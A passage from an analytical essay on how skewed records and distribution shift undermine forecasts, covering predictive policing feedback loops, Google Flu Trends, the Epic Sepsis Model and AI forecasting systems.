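A crime can enter the record when a victim or witness reports it or when an officer discovers it. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites American survey figures for 2018, when the police learned of 63 percent of robberies, 61 percent of aggravated assaults, 38 percent of simple assaults and 25 percent of rapes and sexual assaults.

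### How ten crimes can rank below five

Suppose a new hotspot has twice as much crime as an old one, but people there rarely call the police.

| Place | Actual crimes a month | Share recorded | Recorded crimes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hotspot | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Old hotspot | 5 | 60% | 3 |
| Old hotspot with extra patrols | 5 | 80% | 4 |

A model that uses only these records ranks the old hotspot first. With complete records, a 12-month moving average would rank the new hotspot first after six months. With these records it never does, because the new hotspot would need more than 15 actual crimes a month to rank first. If police then follow the model's ranking, patrol the old hotspot and discover crimes that nobody had reported, that threshold rises to 20 crimes a month.

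The error is a lasting bias while recording rates stay fixed, but it becomes measurement shift when they change, which can happen quickly. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) describes how New York's police moved their enforcement against public marijuana possession from transit stops and tourist areas to public housing in Brooklyn and Queens. Arrests for the offence rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. Arrests by the housing police rose from none to 3,769, while those by the transit police fell from 499 in 1995 to 57. A model trained on those arrests would have identified new hotspots at the housing projects even if people smoked in the same places as before.

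Reporting can also fall sharply. After police officers in Milwaukee beat a man named Frank Jude, the city's minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls, according to research that Isaac cites. A forecaster would have mistaken the drop in calls for a drop in crime. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a model of policy in Bolivia, allows for the opposite effect, in which reforms build trust in the police and recorded crime rises even though no more people become victims.

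### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug crime records. This is the best-known test of a forecaster on skewed records, but it was a simulation, so no patrols followed the forecasts.

They needed an estimate of drug use that didn't come from the police. As Ursula Whitcher of the American Mathematical Society explains, they built an artificial population that matched the 2010 census by age, sex, race, income and home location. They then used a national health survey to give each person a probability of having used illegal drugs in the past year. Estimated use was similar across racial groups, though slightly higher among white people, at just over 15 percent. But police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in parts of West Oakland and along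 International Boulevard as in areas outside those clusters.

The algorithm produced a forecast for every day of 2011 and kept flagging the places with the most past records. Police following these forecasts would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and other groups at about 1.5 times the white rate.

Critics objected that people don't always use drugs at home, so a map of users' homes is a poor map of drug crime. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the human rights group where Lum worked, replies that about 65 percent of the incidents were for possession and that most drug use happens indoors. This defence is fair for possession but less convincing for the other third of incidents, because street dealing could concentrate recorded crime in a few places even if the police treated every neighbourhood alike. So the study is good evidence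 that the forecasts repeated the pattern in the records, but weaker evidence of how much of that pattern came from policing.

PredPol also said that it didn't forecast drug crime or use arrest data. Isaac points to emails in which the company's lobbyist listed drug crime among the crimes it could predict. Still, the choice of crime matters a lot, because drug users rarely report themselves, so records of drug crime depend heavily on where officers look.

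The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined the company's real predictions. In Haverhill, Massachusetts, the predictions pointed to neighbourhoods with three times the Latino population and twice the low-income population of the city average. Predictions alone can't show whether those neighbourhoods also had more crime. Oakland's city council voted unanimously in January 2021 to ban predictive policing, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*.

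### The feedback loop as an urn

In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac gave each targeted cell a 20 percent chance per day of additional discovered crimes. The algorithm's predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the cells it had already chosen. Crimes that patrols discover raise a cell's score, which brings the patrols back, while cells without patrols add no such discoveries to the record.

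Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain this with an urn. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes in. The chance that the next new ball is red is

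n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

where n is the number of balls for a neighbourhood and λ is the chance of finding a crime there on a visit. Without the feedback, it would be λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B).

If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime but A starts with 90 of 100 balls, about 90 percent of new records will come from A, and the officer never learns that crime is equal. If crime differs even slightly, say 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn eventually sends every patrol to B, whereas a split in proportion to crime would send 52 percent there.

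The loop can be very slow. On the average path from an equal start, the number of B's balls would have to grow to about 31 billion times its starting value before B had 90 percent of the urn. The loop works much faster when the difference in crime is larger or the forecaster forgets old records. In a simulation with Oakland's drug data, each ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 days, the urn moved towards sending every patrol to the neighbourhood with more estimated drug use, although that neighbourhood had only 56.7 percent of the total for the two.

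The loop can start without real hotspots. In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) simulated crimes placed at random across 1,600 cells, and made them more likely to be recorded where PredPol's algorithm gave higher scores. False hotspots formed by day 10, but none formed when patrols added no records, so the patrols caused them, not the algorithm alone. But some of these runs had 16,000 crimes a day, or ten per cell, far more than any real city has. With realistic numbers, the loop was weaker, though recorded crime then bore little relation to actual crime.

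### What victims' reports can fix

PredPol's defenders reply that police mostly learn about burglary, robbery and serious violence from victims, whose calls don't depend on where officers are. About 80 percent of crime reports come from victims or witnesses and about 6 percent from police on the scene, according to figures in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024).

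The table uses the formula from Ensign and colleagues' urn model to estimate how much this helps in the same two Oakland neighbourhoods. It assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much there is.

| Weight of patrol discoveries in the record | Long-run share of patrols in the busier neighbourhood |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 7% | 56.9% |
| None | 56.7% (the correct share) |

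The 7 percent row matches a record in which 6 crimes come from patrols for every 80 from victims and witnesses. At that level the loop almost disappears. This is a strong argument against the loop for crimes that victims usually report, but it doesn't apply to drug possession. Ensign and colleagues found that PredPol's algorithm stayed vulnerable to the loop in simulations that included many reported crimes, so the urn model may understate the problem. Police presence may also affect reporting a little. Isaac cites a study of 26 American cities in which 10 percent more officers per resident was associated with a 1.54 percent higher reporting rate for household theft.

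For crimes that patrols discover, Ensign and colleagues propose a correction in which the software discards a larger share of discoveries from places that officers visit more often. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal crime, officers find one crime per visit, and 90 of 100 visits go to A. The raw record has 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The correction gives each discovery in A a 10 percent chance of being kept and each discovery in B a 90 percent chance, which leaves about 9 in each. In the simulations, the correction brought patrols close to the correct split.

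The correction works only if the police label every record as reported or discovered, and in the example it discards 82 of 100 records. A neighbourhood that officers never visit has no discoveries to keep, so an emerging hotspot there doesn't appear in the records until somebody reports a crime. The correction also assumes that residents everywhere are equally likely to report a crime.

### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

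Akpinar and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption fails. They took reporting rates from a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá's 19 urban districts. The share of victims who had told the police ranged from 13 percent in Usaquén to 33 percent in Antonio Nariño and Usme.

The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes to match each district's survey results. They trained one self-exciting model on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. Each day, each model selected 50 one-square-kilometre cells, about 5.7 percent of the city. They repeated the whole procedure 50 times. Because the artificial crimes came from the same kind of model as the forecasts, nearly all the difference between the two models' forecasts was due to reporting.

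The model trained on all crimes predicted about the right number of hotspots in each district. The model trained on reported crimes predicted only 20.4 percent as many as it should have in Usaquén, but 126.1 percent as many in Kennedy, where 28 percent of victims reported. On average, a cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15 percent reported, needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy to be predicted as a hotspot. A moving average did about as badly, so the problem isn't specific to the self-exciting model.

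Patrols had no effect on the records in this simulation, so forecasts can be badly skewed even if victims' reports do prevent feedback loops.

Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hotspots in most districts close to the correct figure, but often put them in the wrong cells. If a cell in Usaquén has five actual crimes and the reporting rate is 13 percent, there is about a 50 percent chance that none of them is reported, and a moving average of zero is still zero after division. A neighbouring cell with one reported crime is counted as having 7.7. A better correction would need a reporting rate for every cell, which means a separate survey in hundreds of small areas. Surveys also usually record where victims live, which may not be where they were robbed.

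The bias doesn't reliably fall on the poor, so a department can't assume it knows which way its own records are biased. Reporting rates were low both in Usaquén, one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, and in Ciudad Bolívar, one of the poorest, where the rate was 17 percent. American research is also mixed. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which assaults with a Black victim and a Black offender had the highest reporting rate of any racial pairing, while Isaac cites a long-run study in which non-white victims were less likely to report. Moews cites research in which people's willingness to report depended more on whether they saw the police as just and legitimate than on whether they thought them effective.

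### Three forecasters in Baltimore

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) simulates patrols, the crimes they discover and residents' reports together. It compares PredPol's algorithm with two kernel density maps, one based on the past month's crime and one on at least a year's. The simulation covered 300 days from January 2019 and treated Baltimore's police records as the actual crime.

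Each simulated officer had a 50 percent chance of discovering any crime in the neighbourhood, so k officers discovered it with probability

1 − 0.5ᵏ

The team ran eight scenarios 20 times each, varying the number of officers (40 or 400), the type of crime (all crime or aggravated assault only), and whether residents also reported 40 percent of crimes.

PredPol's patrols discovered the largest share of crime in seven of the eight scenarios. They also had the smallest racial gap in six, measured by comparing each neighbourhood's share of police with its share of crime. But they became less evenly spread over the city in all eight scenarios, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the longer-memory map. On the final day, the longer-memory map was the most accurate in six scenarios, so PredPol's lead might not have lasted, although a single day is a noisy measure.

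With data on all crime, the feedback loop mostly shifted PredPol's patrols towards White neighbourhoods, but with data on aggravated assault alone, it mostly shifted them towards Black ones. The Oakland result therefore may not hold for other cities or other crimes.

Semsar and colleagues suggest that residents' reports can draw patrols to an emerging hotspot, which spreads policing more evenly until officers become concentrated there. This would usefully limit the feedback loop, but the study doesn't measure how long patrols take to shift.

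The simulation probably exaggerates the feedback loop. In it, three officers would discover 87.5 percent of all crime in a neighbourhood, whereas real police discover few of the crimes on record. It also leaves out any crime that patrols would prevent. However, it omits one source of forecasting error, the problem found in Bogotá, because it gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate.

### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

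Researchers connected with PredPol also had evidence from real patrols. In 2018, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler compared arrests by race on the algorithm days and analyst days of the Los Angeles field trial and found no significant difference. Akpinar and colleagues add that arrests were higher in the predicted places, but similar or lower after adjusting for the crime rate there.

The trial is reasonable evidence that switching from analysts to the algorithm did not make arrests more racially uneven. It can't show that either map was fair, because the arrests would also match if both maps sent officers to the same over-policed streets. Semsar and colleagues point out that the comparison didn't examine where patrols become concentrated after long use. Chapman and colleagues note that the trial was limited to burglary and vehicle crime, so it provides little evidence about crimes that officers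 mostly discover themselves.

Semsar and colleagues describe another study by Brantingham, which tested how much misclassification it takes to change a forecasting model's estimates. He removed or added between 2 and 20 percent of crimes, as if officers had downgraded or upgraded them. Removing crimes changed the estimates noticeably only when the share removed was substantial, but adding them had a noticeable effect from 10 percent. Small errors therefore make little difference to the model, but reporting rates can vary widely. In Bogotá, victims in some districts were more than twice as likely to report a crime as victims in others.

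### Why a good accuracy score is no reassurance

When the causes of crime move and people report as before, the new crimes eventually appear in the record at places the model scored low. A separate accuracy score for quiet cells can reveal this error. It can't reveal errors caused by unequal recording, because the records used to train the model and score its forecasts are missing the same crimes.

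In the example with ten crimes and five, suppose the department can patrol only one hotspot.

| Choice | Share of recorded crime | Share of recorded crime after extra patrols at the old hotspot | Share of actual crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old hotspot | 60% | 67% | 33% |
| New hotspot | 40% | 33% | 67% |

An ordinary accuracy test favours the wrong choice, and the feedback loop makes that choice look even better. Retraining on newer records would not help. A sudden change in reporting, like the one in Milwaukee, could lower the accuracy score but would look like a change in crime.

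Chapman and colleagues could compare forecasts with both recorded and actual crime because they had simulated the crimes. A police department can't make that comparison, and evidence from outside its records is rarely detailed enough to check the forecast for a single street.

Comparing similar places is a partial check. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) uses crime records to find areas that resemble each other, then looks for any whose reporting profile differs from the others. This can help an auditor decide where to look, but it doesn't estimate how many crimes are missing from the records. If people in all the similar areas have stopped calling the police, no area will stand out.

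## The same weakness outside policing: flu estimates and sepsis alerts

Flu and sepsis forecasts are easier to check than crime forecasts. Doctors report flu-like illness to a national system every week, and a hospital can usually tell within days whether a patient had sepsis, a dangerous response to infection that damages the organs. This has let researchers measure the errors of two well-known health forecasting systems, Google Flu Trends and the Epic Sepsis Model.

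### Estimating flu from Google searches

Google Flu Trends, which started in November 2008, estimated the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already reported this figure, but with a delay of one to two weeks, while Google's estimates took about a day.

Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, describe the method. Google's engineers counted the 50 million most common searches week by week and kept about 40 whose counts had risen and fallen with the CDC's figures. The model then estimated I, the share of visits for flu-like illness, from Q, the share of all searches that were on this list:

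ln(I / (1 − I)) = a + b × ln(Q / (1 − Q))

The engineers fitted a and b to past flu seasons. If b is 1 and people with flu start making half as many of the listed searches, the estimate falls by about half, even if just as many people are ill.

The searches were on the list because they had matched the CDC's figures, and many had only an indirect link to flu. Searches about complications such as pneumonia made up 42 percent of the volume, and searches about flu symptoms 8 percent. The training years contained only ordinary seasonal flu.

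The swine flu pandemic reached the United States in spring 2009. The table's figures come from *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013). "Excess" means visits above the usual level for the time of year, added up over the outbreak.

| Outbreak in the US | Official peak, share of visits | Google's peak | Google's excess as a share of the official excess |
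|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Autumn 2009, updated model | 7.7% | 7.1% | 74% |
| Winter 2012–13, updated model | 6.1% | 10.6% | 268% |

The original model missed the spring wave almost completely. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still matched the official figures, but there were too few searches about bronchitis and pneumonia for the number of visits. This was concept shift, since the same number of searches now corresponded to more illness. There may also have been measurement shift. Cook and colleagues point out that people with mild symptoms were quicker to see a doctor in the first weeks of the pandemic, which would have raised the official figure without any more infections.

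Google introduced a new model that September, using about 160 searches more directly about flu. Its training data included the first months of the pandemic, and it followed the autumn wave fairly well. Three years later it overestimated a moderately severe season by a factor of 2.7. Olson and colleagues suspect that news coverage changed how people searched. Google had also changed its search engine. In 2011, for example, it began suggesting additional search terms, which could have increased flu searches without any increase in flu. Outsiders could not separate these explanations because Google never published the list of searches the model used.

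Cook and colleagues, three of whom worked at Google, concluded that both models had performed well before and during the pandemic. They relied largely on correlation, which Olson and colleagues consider inadequate. During the spring wave that the original model missed, its national estimates had an R² of 0.91 with the official figures because they rose and fell at the same times, even though they barely changed in size. (Cook and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.29 for that wave, using slightly different dates and leaving out the two weeks with the most news coverage.) The Chicago crime model's average AUC has a similar limitation, because it can stay high when a cell's scores are far too low.

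### Last week's official figure

In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) tested a much simpler method, which used the most recent official figure, unchanged, as the estimate for the current week. According to Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, this was more accurate than Google Flu Trends in a test period from March 2007 to August 2015 that included three updates to Google's model.

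Kandula and Shaman (2019) give the best defence of Google's estimates in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*. They object that critics compared Google with final official figures, which nobody had at the time. The CDC released its first figures six days after each week ended and revised them for weeks afterwards, so Kandula and Shaman used the figures available on each date. They also built a corrected version that combined Google's estimates with the previous three weeks of official data. The table shows each method's mean squared error for the country and its ten regions, where lower is better.

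| Flu seasons | Official data projected one week ahead | Google alone | Google corrected with official data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11, 2011–12, 2013–14 and 2014–15 | 0.301 | 0.382 | 0.215 |
| 2012–13 | 0.431 | 5.753 | 0.617 |

In the four ordinary seasons, Google's estimates alone were less accurate than a projection from the official data, but combining the two was more accurate than either. In 2012–13, the correction removed 89 percent of Google's error, but the remaining error was still larger than that of a projection from the official data alone. So the searches contained useful information, as long as somebody kept checking them against recent outcomes. Google ended the service in 2015.

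Repeating last week's figure works for flu because the counts are large. American clinics in the CDC's network reported over 4.5 million flu-like visits in the ten seasons that Olson and colleagues studied, or about 8,800 a week. Chance alone would change such a count by only about 1 percent. Last week's count is almost useless to a police department forecasting a Pittsburgh hotspot with 0.2 serious violent crimes a month, because about 19 weeks out of 20 have no recorded crimes of that kind.

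American flu forecasting now relies more on health outcomes than on search data. According to *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026), the CDC combines about 30 teams' weekly forecasts of laboratory-confirmed hospital admissions. Seasons still differ a good deal. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* reports that admissions peaked in February at more than 50,000 a week in 2024–25, after peaking in December at under 30,000 in each of the previous two seasons. New models still have to beat a baseline forecast that repeats the current count.

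### A weak alert, then a pandemic

Epic Systems sells the electronic record systems that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient's risk of sepsis so that staff can start treatment early. The first version was a form of logistic regression whose inputs included laboratory results, medication and demographic data. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

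In the best-known independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. It raised alerts on 18 percent of hospitalizations and missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, as the clinical review *From Algorithm to Bedside* recounts.

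In every 1,000 hospitalizations, that comes to about 70 cases of sepsis and 180 patients with alerts. The alerts caught about 23 of the 70 cases, while 180 patients chosen at random would have included about 13.

The model was already weak before the pandemic. The test covered December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Epic's own tests had given better results partly because Epic identified sepsis from billing codes. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers calls that definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model's first version also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so some of the model's warnings may have added little to what they knew.

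The pandemic then changed which patients hospitals treated. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found a similar increase in alerts elsewhere when they compared the period three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the period three weeks after it.

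| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone. This is covariate shift, and it would raise the share of patients with alerts even if the model worked as well as before. But the missing patients can't explain the whole increase. Even if none of them would have had an alert, the remaining 6,634 patients would have had the same 953 alerts, or 14 percent. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients or from patients whose symptoms looked like sepsis to the model.

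COVID-19 can cause a high fever without a bacterial infection, and Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* attributes Michigan's false alarms to a changed relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept shift. But more than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many alerts may have correctly identified people in danger. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their figures can't show how much of the increase was false alarms. Michigan's decision to pause the alerts was sensible either way, since staff can't act on alerts they have stopped trusting.

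### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, though more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

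The improvement is large, but the alert threshold a hospital needs still varies widely from site to site. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or get far more false alarms. Even with a suitable threshold at each site, only 13 to 26 percent of patients with an alert went on to develop sepsis.

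The result also depends on what counts as one prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, published in June 2026, reports an AUC of 0.86 when each hospitalization counts once. When every score during a stay counts separately, the AUC falls to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. The second result would matter more to a nurse responding to a particular alert.

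Neither result shows that the new version would stay accurate in another pandemic. Wong, Currey and colleagues collected their data immediately after each health system had tuned and introduced the model, when its training data were most recent. Testing for distribution shift would require scoring the unchanged model again after several years.

### Why correcting the inputs is not enough

P(Y|X) changed, or probably did, in both the flu search and sepsis score cases. Liu, Wang and colleagues found in *On the need for a language describing distribution shifts* (2023) that such changes are common in tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) explains why tables differ from photographs. People agree on whether a photograph shows a dog wherever they see it, so the relation between image and label is stable. Tables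 usually leave out some causes of the outcome, as crime records do, so the relation is less stable. The subtitle of *When Shift Happens* (2025), "Confounding Is to Blame", points to a similar cause, a hidden factor that affects both inputs and outcome.

Most research on shift has nevertheless concentrated on covariate shift. A standard remedy is to reweight the training data so that they resemble the new data. Each old example with inputs x gets the weight

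w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Suppose 10 percent of a hospital's patients used to have a fever, and 30 percent of those had bacterial sepsis, compared with 2 percent of the other patients. In a pandemic, 40 percent have a fever, but only 10 percent of those have bacterial sepsis, because most have a virus. Reweighting the old records to match the new share of patients with a fever gives the old patients with a fever a weight of 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 and the others a weight of 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67.

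The reweighted data now have the right share of fevers. But 30 percent of the feverish patients in them still have sepsis, because reweighting makes copies of old patients and can't change what happened to them. The model therefore expects sepsis in

0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 13.2 percent

of patients, when the true share is

0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 5.2 percent

Reweighting would not change the model in the earlier nightlife example. The new strips open on streets with the same low-crime histories as before, so P(X) has not changed and every weight is 1.

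More elaborate methods have the same limitation if they use the inputs of new cases but not their outcomes. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested several on intensive-care patients. For every 100 patients in 2017–2019, 11 of whom had sepsis, a model trained on 2008–2010 data missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in 2008–2010. Another model learned from patients up to 2016 plus 1,500 recent patients whose outcomes it did not see. It missed about as many cases as a model trained in the ordinary way on the data up to 2016.

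Research on other kinds of data has reached similar conclusions. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation* examined 7,650 cases in which a model trained on one place made predictions for another, using American survey data on income, mobility and public health coverage. Methods designed to withstand shift did little to help. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found that models with better ordinary accuracy also tend to be more accurate after a shift. It is therefore reasonable to start with the most accurate model, but ordinary accuracy is not enough, because the most accurate model of total crime in Pittsburgh was a moving average that could not predict a rise in any cell.

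To correct for a change in P(Y|X), a forecaster needs either outcomes from after the change or an input that describes what changed. For example, a hospital could add COVID-19 test results as an input, but the model would still need outcomes from some patients with the disease to learn how a positive test relates to the risk of bacterial sepsis.

### How the health cases differ from crime

| | Google Flu Trends | Epic Sepsis Model | Records-only crime model |
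|---|---|---|---|
| Was the cause among the inputs? | No, only searches that tended to accompany illness | Partly, through signs of illness in the patient's record | No, only past crimes |
| How soon did outcomes arrive? | First figures after six days, then revisions | Usually within hours or days | Days or weeks for a report, if anyone made one |
| Could acting on the forecast change the data? | Slightly, through news coverage and searching | Yes, through tests and treatment | Yes, through prevented and discovered crimes |

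The sepsis model had the best inputs of the three because laboratory results describe a patient's current condition, while crime records describe a street's past. But it still had trouble when a new cause produced the same signs, much as a crime model that relies on the locations of bars would make poor predictions during a lockdown.

Health forecasters also learn of their errors much sooner. Michigan recorded 1,345 encounters with sepsis over the four months covered by the 2026 study, or about 11 a day. If the relation between fever and sepsis changed, the hospital could have hundreds of new examples within a month or two. A crime forecaster for a whole city may have as many examples, but they are spread over thousands of cells, and a cell that has just become dangerous may have only one or two.

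Acting on a forecast complicates the data in medicine, as it does in policing. Wong, Currey and colleagues defined suspected infection by a laboratory culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert more likely to count as correct, as in the feedback loop from patrols. Early treatment might also prevent organ damage and make a good warning look false, just as a successful patrol can make a good crime forecast look false. At the four health systems, the rate of recorded sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version arrived. This is somewhat reassuring, but all four were already using alerts from the old version.

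Crime forecasting is the hardest of the three cases, mainly because its outcomes are so sparse.

### Would a broader forecaster do better?

General-purpose AI forecasters don't have a fixed list of inputs. In September 2026, AI systems took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Two months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had likely matched elite human forecasters on a separate set of questions.

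These systems use large language models, which read the news and other sources much as a human forecaster would. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, some developers add data from behind paywalls, or have models from several companies investigate different parts of a question and debate the answer. In Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), a system from the start-up FutureSearch forecasts whether the rate of colds will halve by 2040. It started three helper programs and read 16 websites within two minutes, and after five minutes it put the chance at 7 percent.

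Such a system could have used information about some of the causes that crime records leave out. If its inputs had included the insurers' warning about Kias and Hyundais and the news from Milwaukee, it might have raised its car-theft forecast for Chicago before thefts rose there. Lockdown dates and plans to demolish housing were also public.

But the contest did not test street-level crime. Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce* gives examples of its questions, such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Each question has one answer and concerns a subject that people write about publicly. A patrol forecast has to rank thousands of cells every week, and nothing is written about most of them. News from Milwaukee could not have shown which Chicago streets had the most vulnerable cars, and local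 vehicle registrations would have helped a narrow model too.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. At five minutes per question, one copy of the system would take about 583 hours to cover Pittsburgh's roughly 7,000 cells, but many copies can run at once.

More information also doesn't guarantee a better forecast. In the Kent trial, a human analyst who studied intelligence on known offenders predicted fewer crimes than PredPol's formula did from the records alone. An AI system might use such intelligence better, but the Metaculus results don't show whether it would.

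*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) treats the move to unfamiliar kinds of question as an open problem. About a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how one event would affect another. One of the paper's examples is how a cut in police funding would affect crime. A forecaster would have to answer this kind of question well to predict an emerging hotspot from its cause, such as how many more assaults there will be if a bar opens on a street.

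Researchers could test this on past events. Developers already give their systems snapshots of old information and rerun the same questions with different instructions. For the car thefts, researchers could give a system a records-only forecast for each cell in Chicago, along with material from before June 2022 only, and have it adjust the forecasts. The underlying language model's training data would also have to end before that date, since later data might include how the thefts turned out.
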